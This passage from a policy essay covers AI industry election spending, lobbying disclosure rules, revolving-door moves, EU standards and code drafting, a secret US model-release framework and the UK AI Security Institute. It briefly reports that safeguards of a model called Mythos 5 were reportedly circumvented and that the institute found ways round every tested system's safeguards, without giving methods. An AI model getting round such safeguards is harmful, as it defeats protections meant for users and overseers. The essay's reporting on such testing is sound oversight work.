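After June the networks spent much less. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries but only $8.5 million into the general election by late October, according to Sledge (2026) in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election*. Contested general-election races had received 5% of their direct spending, which would be about $3 million. Campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

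The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where American Mission and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. White's election-night count was $4.1 million, and both figures include money from Graham's primary. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

Public First also lost in Florida's 25th District, where its Republican arm spent $857,000 on Scott Singer and Think Big spent $260,000 supporting the winner, Democrat Jared Moskowitz. In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Democrats won across the country that night, so most of these results would probably have been the same without the money.

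### Whether losing means it didn't matter

In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If he meant that it was not winning close races, the results support his claim. But donors may have other aims, and the Bores race is only one case.

Leading the Future gained little from Lasher's win over Bores if its aim was to change how the district's member votes. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". The spending makes more sense as a warning to other candidates, since Bores's defeat could deter them even if the winner was no friendlier to the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, also interpreted it as a warning in Fortune (2026),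 and Larsen said he had entered the race because of threats to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation.

Spending in safe seats makes sense if its purpose is to gain influence with members rather than to change results. Think Big spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on Yvette Clarke, both New York Democrats in safe seats, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. In New Jersey it spent $650,000 on Rob Menendez, who was running advertisements that disparaged AI data centres, as New Jersey Globe pointed out, so it probably did not choose him for his views on AI. Clarke and Menendez both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation, so a group that wanted access to lawmakers had reason to support them. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that a few friends who can stop regulation may be as useful as friends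 who can pass laws. That is right, because a bill can be blocked at so many stages in Congress. Nobody has yet shown, though, that any of these members changed a clause in a bill.

If Bores's defeat deterred other legislators, they would introduce fewer AI safety bills. Suppose 100 legislators each have a 20% chance of sponsoring one in a given year, so that about 20 do. If the defeat lowers that chance to 15%, about 15 will. But the number would vary by four or five from year to year through chance alone, so a drop from 20 to 15 would be easy to miss.

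There are reports of such caution. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that it will often be "easier to say nothing". Bores warned that the attacks would deter others. Yet Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill a month after he lost, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published theirs two weeks after the midterms. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won his state Senate primary the same night Bores lost. These examples cover only legislators who went ahead, since those who kept quiet don't appear in the record.

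The AI industry's threat also differs from Fairshake's in 2024 because other donors will now pay to defend the candidates it targets. Bores got $18 million in support, whereas a Democrat attacked over crypto could expect little help on that scale. A legislator who writes a safety bill may now expect both attacks and support. The support weakens the deterrent, but it also makes the legislator dependent on one group of AI donors for protection from another. Bores's opponents used this dependence against him throughout the campaign.

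### The same money under other rules

In Britain, Think Big could have spent up to £700 against Bores during the campaign. In Canada, it could have spent up to about C$5,000 in his district. French law would have barred both the corporate gifts and the advertisements. German law would have allowed much of the spending, but German parties choose their own candidates, so there is no open primary in which a company could punish a politician.

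These rules protect individual legislators from threats but do much less to limit companies' access to politicians. Companies already had easy access to British ministers, and one that wanted more could still give Labour or the Conservatives any sum. Because party leaders decide which bills reach a vote, a large gift to a party might even buy more influence in Britain than the same amount spread over a hundred members of Congress.

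Campaign-finance law can't be the main factor in whether a safety law passes. California lets companies spend without limit on state elections and has SB 53, while Britain has tight limits and no AI bill. Campaign-finance law may have more effect on what a sponsor dares to put in the bill.

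## Lobbying registers and revolving-door rules

Companies also lobby between elections, and a democracy can hardly forbid them to talk to officials. But it can require lobbyists to sign a public register, and it can stop officials from selling their contacts as soon as they leave office. Hogan and Bitonti's *Regulation of lobbying* cites a count of 18 countries with dedicated lobbying laws, 14 of which have passed them since 2000.

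### What a lobbying law can require

A lobbying register is a public list of lobbyists or of the organisations they work for. Usually only a small fraction of lobbyists join a voluntary register. Where registration is mandatory, lobbyists who don't register risk losing access to officials, being fined or, in some countries, going to prison. Some governments don't require registration, but their officials meet only registered lobbyists.

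Registration alone shows little more than that a company has lobbyists. Stronger laws also require lobbyists to report their spending, the bills they lobby on, the officials they contact and what they ask for. The last two items matter most for comparing companies' requests with successive drafts of a bill.

Few lobbying laws require full disclosure. In the United States, companies report their federal lobbying costs every quarter, along with the bills they lobbied on and the chamber or agency they contacted, but they don't have to name the person they spoke to. Irish lobbyists have to report which official they contacted and what result they wanted, but not the cost. Since 2024, German lobbyists have had to identify the legislation they want to influence and upload their main position papers. A government can also publish a legislative footprint, a short report in which officials list who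 contributed to a law and explain which suggestions the drafters accepted. Officials usually know better than lobbyists what changed the text.

Revolving-door rules usually set a waiting period during which former officials may not lobby. Chari, Hogan and colleagues, in *Time to Regulate Lobbying!*, recommend one or two years and warn that anything longer might infringe a person's right to earn a living. Former US senators must wait two years and former House members one. In Canada, former ministers and senior officials must wait five years.

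These rules don't work without enforcement. Chari and colleagues found that the authorities that run registers are often understaffed, and that fewer lobbyists register where nobody can audit the entries or punish false ones.

### Comparing the laws by score

The robustness of a lobbying law is how much transparency and accountability it guarantees. *Comparative analysis of robustness measures* (2026) tests four indices of robustness on sixteen laws. Chari and colleagues prefer the one that the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative organisation, devised for US states. Coders use the text of a law to answer 48 questions about the definition of a lobbyist, registration, spending by lobbyists and their employers, electronic filing, public access, waiting periods and enforcement. Some answers earn more points than others, and the maximum is 100. A score of 60 or more counts as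 high robustness, below 30 as low, and anything in between as medium.

The scores below come from Hogan and Bitonti.

| Rules scored | Score | Robustness | What the public learns about a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 62 | High | The bill, the chamber or agency, and total spending |
| Canada, 2008 | 50 | Medium | The senior official and the subject |
| EU, 2021 | 44 | Medium | The lobbyist's budget and the laws that interest them |
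| Ireland, 2015 | 37 | Medium | The official and the result the lobbyist wanted |
| United Kingdom, 2014 | 28 | Low | The clients of consultant lobbyists |
| Germany, 1951 | 17 | Low | Almost nothing |

Ireland and Britain score only nine points apart on the index, but the British law would miss most AI lobbying because it covers consultants who lobby for paying clients and not employees who lobby for their own company. Chari and colleagues estimate that such laws often reach only 1–5% of the lobbying industry. If OpenAI sent its own staff to lobby an Irish minister, they would have to report the meeting and what they wanted from it. In Britain they wouldn't have to report anything, and the public would depend on the government's own lists of ministers' meetings, which the index doesn't count.

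The United States scores 25 points more than Ireland, partly because the index gives points for reporting spending. But an Irish lobbying return would be more useful for finding out whether a company had changed a clause in a bill. A high score means that a law requires a lot of disclosure, which may not include the information needed to identify capture.

Scores also go out of date. The American rules scored 36 before Congress strengthened them in 2007. Germany's 17 is for the voluntary list that its parliament, the Bundestag, kept until a mandatory register replaced it in 2022. Lobbying for an AI company helped bring about that change. In 2020 the press revealed that Philipp Amthor, a Christian Democrat member, had lobbied the economics minister for Augustus Intelligence, an American AI start-up in which he held share options. Amthor called it a mistake, and prosecutors declined to open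 an investigation. Within weeks of the revelation, the governing parties agreed to a register after resisting one for years.

### Whether the rules change policy

Most cross-national research examines why countries adopt lobbying laws, not what the laws achieve. *Investigating the Introduction and the Robustness of Lobbying Laws* (Crepaz, 2017) covers 34 countries from 1995 to 2014. Countries were more likely to adopt a law if international organisations promoted the idea or other states already had one. Press coverage of corruption scandals led politicians to propose lobbying bills, but the bills generally failed, which Crepaz interprets as symbolic politics. Germany's law is an exception to this pattern.

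Lobbying rules vary more among the American states, and Mendlik (2025) used this variation to look for effects on policy in an undergraduate thesis, *Examining the Effects of State-Level Lobbying Regulations on Policy Outcomes*. Mendlik compares a 2015 index, which scores each state's lobbying rules from 7 (North Dakota and Wyoming) to 19 (Kentucky), with six policies that business cares about, and reports significant links with four of them. States with stricter rules had higher minimum wages and corporate taxes. They were also more likely to adopt California's zero-emission car standards and less likely to have right-to-work laws, which weaken trade unions. Occupational licensing and school choice showed no link.

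The four links are weaker than they sound. Each extra point on the index is associated with a minimum wage 19 cents an hour higher, but the standard error is 13.5 cents, so the result is not significant even at the lenient 10% level on the usual two-sided test. Kentucky, which has the strictest lobbying rules, keeps the lowest minimum wage that federal law allows. The corporate tax result is significant at the 10% level after Mendlik controlled for whether the state votes Democratic. He couldn't control for this in the results on car standards or right-to-work laws, and all 17 states that adopted the car standards voted Democratic in 2016. Of the 26 states with right-to-work laws, 17 already had them by 1958, so lobbying rules scored in 2015 can hardly explain them.

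Mendlik's review of earlier work is more informative than the regressions. In a 2010 survey by Ozymy, state legislators thought interest groups had less influence where the rules were stricter. Flavin found in 2014 that states with stricter rules represented their citizens more equally. Both results are correlations, and the survey measures opinion. Strickland found that strict rules can backfire because lobbyists who face more restrictions are less likely to register. After the Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from advisory committees, some cancelled their registrations.

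The states that have legislated on frontier AI show no simple pattern either. California scores 17 on the 2015 index, but New York and Illinois, which also passed frontier safety bills, score 13, the median. Colorado has the second-strictest rules in the country, with a score of 18, and its legislature replaced its AI law before the original duties took effect.

### From office to company and back

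*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, provides good causal evidence on what former officials sell. It found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by about 24%. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the fall measures what clients had been paying for access to the senator. This supports waiting periods, since contacts lose value as colleagues leave. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which a waiting period of a year or two would only postpone.

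Several senior people have moved between governments and AI companies.

| Person | Public office | Role in the industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the US National Security Agency until February 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 | Four months |
| Cédric O | French digital minister until May 2022 | Adviser to Mistral from its founding in 2023 | About a year |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from October 2025 | 15 months |
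| George Osborne | British finance minister until July 2016 | Joined OpenAI after the company announced his appointment in December 2025 | Nine years |
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer until January 2021, White House science adviser from 2025 | Executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data | Two months on the way out |

Waiting periods restrict lobbying but not employment, so none of these moves broke a rule. The committee that vetted former British ministers' jobs at the time told Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. That period ended in July 2026, four months before Andy Burnham set out his plans for AI. A ban on lobbying may also cover very little, as Cédric O's case shows. France's ethics authority told him to stay away from his former government colleagues for three years, but in 2023 the government itself appointed him to its committee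 on generative AI, so he could advise it without lobbying. Mistral was seeking lighter rules in the AI Act at the time. Macron already wanted Mistral to succeed, though, so O's presence on the committee may have made little difference.

People who move from industry into government face conflict-of-interest rules instead of waiting periods. David Sacks became the White House's AI adviser under ethics waivers while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm. Banning such moves would make it harder for governments to hire the people they need who understand the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would struggle to test those companies' models without them. A sensible rule would distinguish a researcher who gives up any stake in the old employer from an investor who keeps one, but few waiting-period laws do.

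### What AI companies declare

Lobbyists in Washington file reports every quarter. Gold (2026) took Meta's total from the latest reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) added up the lobbying spending reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) covers a wider group of companies, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts what lobbyists earned from AI work.

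Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compile totals from the EU's lobbying register. TechCentral.ie's *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation* (2025) describes the total they published in October 2025, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) contains the one they published in June 2026.

| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
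| $5.9 million | July to September 2026 | Meta's federal lobbying on all subjects |
| $7.5 million | July to September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, all subjects |
| $41 million | January to June 2026 | 11 technology companies and their trade associations, all subjects |
| Almost $130 million | 2025 | What Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work, from any client |
| €151 million | A year, as declared by October 2025 | 733 digital-industry organisations in Brussels, all subjects |
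| €73 million | A year, as declared by May 2026 | Only the 23 technology companies and associations declaring €1 million or more in Brussels |

The second Brussels figure, from seven months later, is about half the first because it leaves out the smaller spenders. Lobbying rose on every like-for-like comparison. Spending grew from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The two groups told MLex that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 (*Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the number of full-time technology lobbyists at 890, up from 699 in 2023.

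The AI developers started lobbying in Washington later. Issue One notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. A company's total doesn't show which side it took, and Anthropic's presumably includes lobbying for federal safety rules.

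Published totals for the same companies' lobbying spending differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia, about $4.4 million in all. POGO reports that spending by the same three rose 23% to $7.5 million in the third quarter, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. One possible reason is that a company's own report includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income, so adding the two sets of filings counts it twice.

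The European figures have a different weakness, because errors in the EU register can overstate lobbying as well as hide it. Hogan and Bitonti call the register mandatory since 2021, while LobbyControl calls it voluntary. Both have a point, because lobbyists need an entry to get certain meetings but nobody can fine them for a false one. After one complaint by the two campaign groups, the register's staff made or obtained corrections worth €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of that was spending that companies had left out. The rest was exaggerated or didn't belong in the register.

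### Why a good register makes a country look worse

Comparing countries by reported lobbying totals is misleading, because a country with a good register appears to have more lobbying than a country without one. Suppose companies spend $10 million on lobbying in each of two countries. The first country's register captures 90% of the spending, and the second's, which covers only consultants, captures 5%. Public records will show $9 million in the first country and $0.5 million in the second, so the first will probably get more press attention.

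Differences between lobbying registers can also distort estimates of how vulnerable governments are to lobbying. Suppose two governments face the same amount of lobbying and each weakens a testing law by 3 points on a ten-point scale, but the first government's register records 18 times as much spending. If the first gave way by a third of a point per million declared, the second gave way by 6 points and would look 18 times as vulnerable. A researcher who used declared spending to measure lobbying effort would mistake a difference in disclosure for a difference in vulnerability.

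POGO can add up what Anthropic spends on lobbying in Washington, but nobody can do the same for London, because the company doesn't have to declare its spending there. Spending in Washington and Brussels can be compared, but only roughly. Meta's third-quarter spending in Washington was about half of the €10 million or more it declares for a whole year in Brussels. The European register also uses a wider definition of lobbying, so Meta's spending in Washington probably exceeds its spending in Brussels by more than these figures suggest.

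Rule changes also distort trends within one country. A tighter register increases declared lobbying even if companies do nothing new, but a harsh one may reduce it because lobbyists stop registering.

### Does disclosure limit capture or only record it?

Supporters of registers argue that officials behave differently when the public can see who lobbied them. A legislator who weakens a bill after meeting a developer may have to explain the meeting, which makes the favour riskier. Registers also let researchers and opponents of the change see what the company asked for, and opponents can then respond.

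One objection to disclosure rules is that they record influence without reducing it. Few voters read lobbying reports, as Mendlik acknowledges, so a legislator risks little by appearing in one. The United States has the most robust national rules in Hogan and Bitonti's table, yet it is where Mahoney found that business lobbyists did best against citizen groups. On election money, Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules but thinks that only an end to unlimited spending would solve the problem. LobbyControl wants a binding register in Brussels and a firewall, modelled on the EU's rules for tobacco lobbyists, that would restrict technology companies' access to officials.

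The American example is weaker evidence against registers than it looks, because companies there can also spend without limit on elections. A more serious objection is that disclosure can come too late. California's lobbying reports are quarterly, and the report covering July to September is due at the end of October. In 2024 a committee amended the testing bill SB 1047 in August, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, about a month before companies had to report what they spent on lobbying over it that summer. Reports filed this late can help historians, but not people trying to save a bill. The public knew about Anthropic's request because its letter came out at the time, not because the lobbying law required it.

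If disclosure limits influence, companies should get less of what they ask for after a government tightens its rules, especially on obscure clauses that newspapers would otherwise ignore. If disclosure only records influence, declared lobbying should rise and companies should succeed as often as before. Germany's changes in 2022 and 2024 would allow a test of these two views, though the scandal that led to the register would complicate it.

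AI bills offer another way to test whether lobbying disclosure affects legislation, because American states keep introducing similar ones. Colorado and Iowa, among others, make lobbyists declare whether they support or oppose each bill, while many states ask only for the bill's number or less. A researcher could track the same audit requirement in both groups of states and record how often it survives. This comparison would need perhaps twenty states to vote on nearly identical text, and so far only a handful have.

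## Regulators, standards bodies and voluntary codes

Lobbying reports usually name a bill, but much of an AI safety law's content is decided after the bill passes. A statute can require a developer to assess serious risks, but it rarely explains how, because few legislators could design the tests and models change faster than statutes do. An agency, a committee of engineers or the drafters of a code of practice have to work out the details. By then most newspapers have stopped covering the law, and the work suits people who can spend months arguing about test procedures, many of whom work for AI companies.

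### Honest officials and selected evidence

*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) starts from the standard reason for delegating decisions to agencies, which is that they can obtain information political leaders can't. With AI, the developers hold most of the information an agency would want.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses the term "information capture" for the control companies gain over regulators through the volume and complexity of what they submit. American agencies must consider the comments they receive, and neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter them, so companies and other participants have reason to send too much. A shorter version of the article (Wagner, 2011) describes agency decisions that only well-informed insiders can follow. Campaign groups with few lawyers will give up on a long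 file well before large companies do.

AI developers can also gain control over a regulator by sending it too little information, since only they have the records of how they trained and tested a model. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests on a new model, each with a 20% chance of revealing a problem. There is an 89% chance that at least one test reveals a problem, but also a 99% chance that at least five find nothing, and the developer can send the regulator only those five results. If the regulator ran five such tests itself, it would have a 67% chance of finding a problem. The regulator in this example is honest and under no pressure, but it approves the model because it has seen only the clean results.

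A regulator under pressure may know that a model is unsafe and approve it anyway, because its head wants a job in the industry or fears a budget cut. Waiting periods and conflict-of-interest rules can help with that, but not with information capture, where officials have been shown only part of the evidence. Information capture does not always involve bad faith. A developer may have sent five results because the form asked for five, and Carpenter and Moss's strict test would then not count it as capture.

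### Standards committees in the European Union

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's official journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few will want to, so in practice the standard determines what the law requires.

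In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the work. National bodies such as Germany's DIN send experts to it, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Civil society groups supplied about 9%.

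A head count doesn't show who wrote which clause. The committee also has some protection against company control. Only the national bodies vote on a finished standard, and the EU tightened this rule in 2022 because companies could vote directly in a third standards organisation. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law. The EU pays some consumer and trade union organisations to take part, although they have no vote. But most decisions come long before the vote, while people write the first draft and answer hundreds of comments on it. A company can assign an engineer to that work for three years, which few campaign groups could afford.

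Engineers are the right people to decide how to measure a system's accuracy. It is less clear that they should decide how much less accurate a hiring tool may be for one group of applicants than for another, a question of fairness that the legislature left open. A committee made up mostly of industry experts will probably treat it as a question of feasibility, which could weaken the law without anyone intending to.

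After missed deadlines, CEN and CENELEC narrowed their drafting process in October 2025. They let small groups of existing experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication after one successful vote instead of the usual two. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were then still due to start in August 2026, so the haste was understandable, but skipping the second vote removed one of the later chances for outsiders to object.

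### The Code of Practice

The Act provided for a code of practice for general-purpose models, which had no harmonised standards. It allows the Commission's AI Office to invite developers to help draft the code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The office opened the drafting to almost anyone with a relevant interest, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

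Participation was wide but unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while many other participants submitted questions in large online meetings where the most popular ones were prioritised. Developers could therefore explain at length why a measure wouldn't work, often without campaign groups being able to hear or answer them.

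The AI Office published three drafts before the final code of July 2025, so outsiders can see what changed. The first draft listed six systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final code requires them to assess four. Discrimination moved to a list of further matters to consider, and automated AI research became one of the capabilities that developers consider when assessing the other risks. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested when the third draft made assessing some risks optional.

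Industry had asked for a narrower list, so its influence may explain the change. But the chairs also had their own reasons, since methods for testing a model for discrimination across a whole society barely existed and other parts of EU law already covered discrimination. The drafts alone don't show how much each of these mattered. The remaining safety chapter still imposes substantial duties. Developers must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, report serious incidents, and bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

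OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Its refusal is some evidence that the companies did not simply get the code they wanted. It also shows a weakness of voluntary codes, because the drafters need signatures and every developer can bargain by threatening not to sign. The threat was weaker here because a company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

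### The framework nobody may read

The United States had no such law behind its voluntary scheme. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework "with AI developers". Developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also stated that these provisions did not authorize compulsory licensing.

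Officials may have shortened the period of access while drafting the order. The Next Web reports that an earlier version had a mandatory 90-day review, but according to Tech Policy Press, the May draft was voluntary and ruled out licensing, as the final order did. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to the agency that approves medicines, so the final order was milder than parts of the administration had wanted.

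Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then switched them off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way around Mythos 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. Its report may have been accurate, but the case shows how much the government's view of a model can depend on what one company chooses to tell it about another.

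The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had announced that, at the government's request, it would limit the initial release of its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The company received a go-ahead for general release on 8 July.

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that this adds up to a de facto licensing system, and gives the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but after the controls on Anthropic, every developer knew what could happen to a company that released a model the government didn't like. Conner works at a think tank opposed to Trump, but the Foundation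 for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the administration's aims, had already reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Whether they are right depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part. Nobody outside the government knows, because no major developer has publicly refused. The controls on Anthropic reportedly began with a security flaw, not a refusal to share a model, and the Center for American Progress accepts that they may have been legitimate. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme without a statute behind it. But a company with a model to sell may not want to spend months finding out, and two weeks after the ban OpenAI behaved as one would expect of a company that thought it needed permission.

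The framework remains secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what it contained. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download.

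Three leading developers thus helped to write rules that their smaller competitors can't read. Semafor reported that some in the industry worry that companies outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know nothing about. This arrangement looks like the old kind of capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep out newcomers. But the exclusion of open models makes this less clear, because it leaves the burden mostly on the companies that commented on the draft.

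Officials have a case for secrecy because, as The Next Web points out, a published review would tell adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. This is a good reason to classify the tests, as the order did, but a poorer reason to hide who has to take part and what they must do. In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

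Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, now citing "grave damage to national security" among other grounds. Most of the pages were emails and a letter telling developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials withheld these partly because they had chosen the partners from confidential customer lists that the companies had supplied.

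Without drafts, reasons or a published text, outsiders cannot check whether the companies changed the framework. The secrecy would hide capture and government bullying of the companies equally well. Developers whose next release depends on officials' goodwill have little reason to complain publicly about either.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more expertise than most regulators but fewer powers. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the technology department. It tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model or stop a release.

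The institute's access to models has depended on what each company was willing to allow. Leading developers promised at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not allowed tests before release. Access improved in late 2024, when the institute tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and the government has since signed agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind. But in 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before the institute received it.

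The arrangement has advantages, because companies share more with a body that can't fine them and the institute's staff can work on a model alongside the people who built it. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, which suggests that it sees more than companies want it to see. But a tester that embarrasses a developer may wait longer for the next model, so the institute has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes and when. There is no sign that it has suppressed a result, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

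The inspection power that ministers are seeking in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would stop companies from blocking tests of their models by refusing to cooperate.

| Arrangement | Who writes the details | What outsiders can read | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Experts sent by national bodies | Drafts put out for comment, and the finished text | It must prove compliance some other way |
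| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, advised by developers and others | Every main draft and the final code | Closer checks, and fines if it breaks the Act |
| US access framework | Officials, with comments from three developers | Nothing official | Nothing on paper, possibly export controls |
| UK testing agreements | The government and each developer | Short public statements | Bad publicity |

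### Who brings evidence to American agencies

American agencies also ask the public for written comments before they decide. If companies were capturing agencies through the information they provide, one might expect company comments to contain the most evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, tested this.

The researchers searched the government's official register for requests and proposals on AI and kept 40 that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and mass mailings, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, against a sample labelled by hand. The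 researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length, the organisation and the request being answered.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives the number of sources that other commenters cited, relative to a business comment of the same length.

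| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations. Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

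The researchers reasonably concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture, but their measure misses much of that idea. Wagner's complaint is that companies send too much, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in length. A developer's most valuable information is also unpublished, so a company could describe its own test results without citing anything and still tell the agency something that no professor could. The study couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests had not led to one.

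The research the study reviews on other subjects provides more evidence about effects. Early work found little sign that business comments swayed agencies, but later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, using more data, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies also often cited comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them. Love argues that this is because agencies answer comments to protect their rules in court.

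### What might protect a regulator

Keeping companies out would be a mistake. They know how their models behave and which tests are feasible. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Much of the safety chapter in the EU's code builds on frameworks that developers had already written for themselves. If Amazon's report on Mythos 5 was accurate, a company also found a danger that the government had missed. A regulator needs this information, but it also needs ways to check it and to learn what the companies left out.

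Hiring expert staff is the most obvious means. The AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay, and its success in breaking AI models' safeguards suggests that higher pay helps attract capable people. But it is only one institution, and it hired some of its staff from the companies it tests. Higher pay should also make staff less likely to leave for industry, though no public salary comes close to what a leading developer offers.

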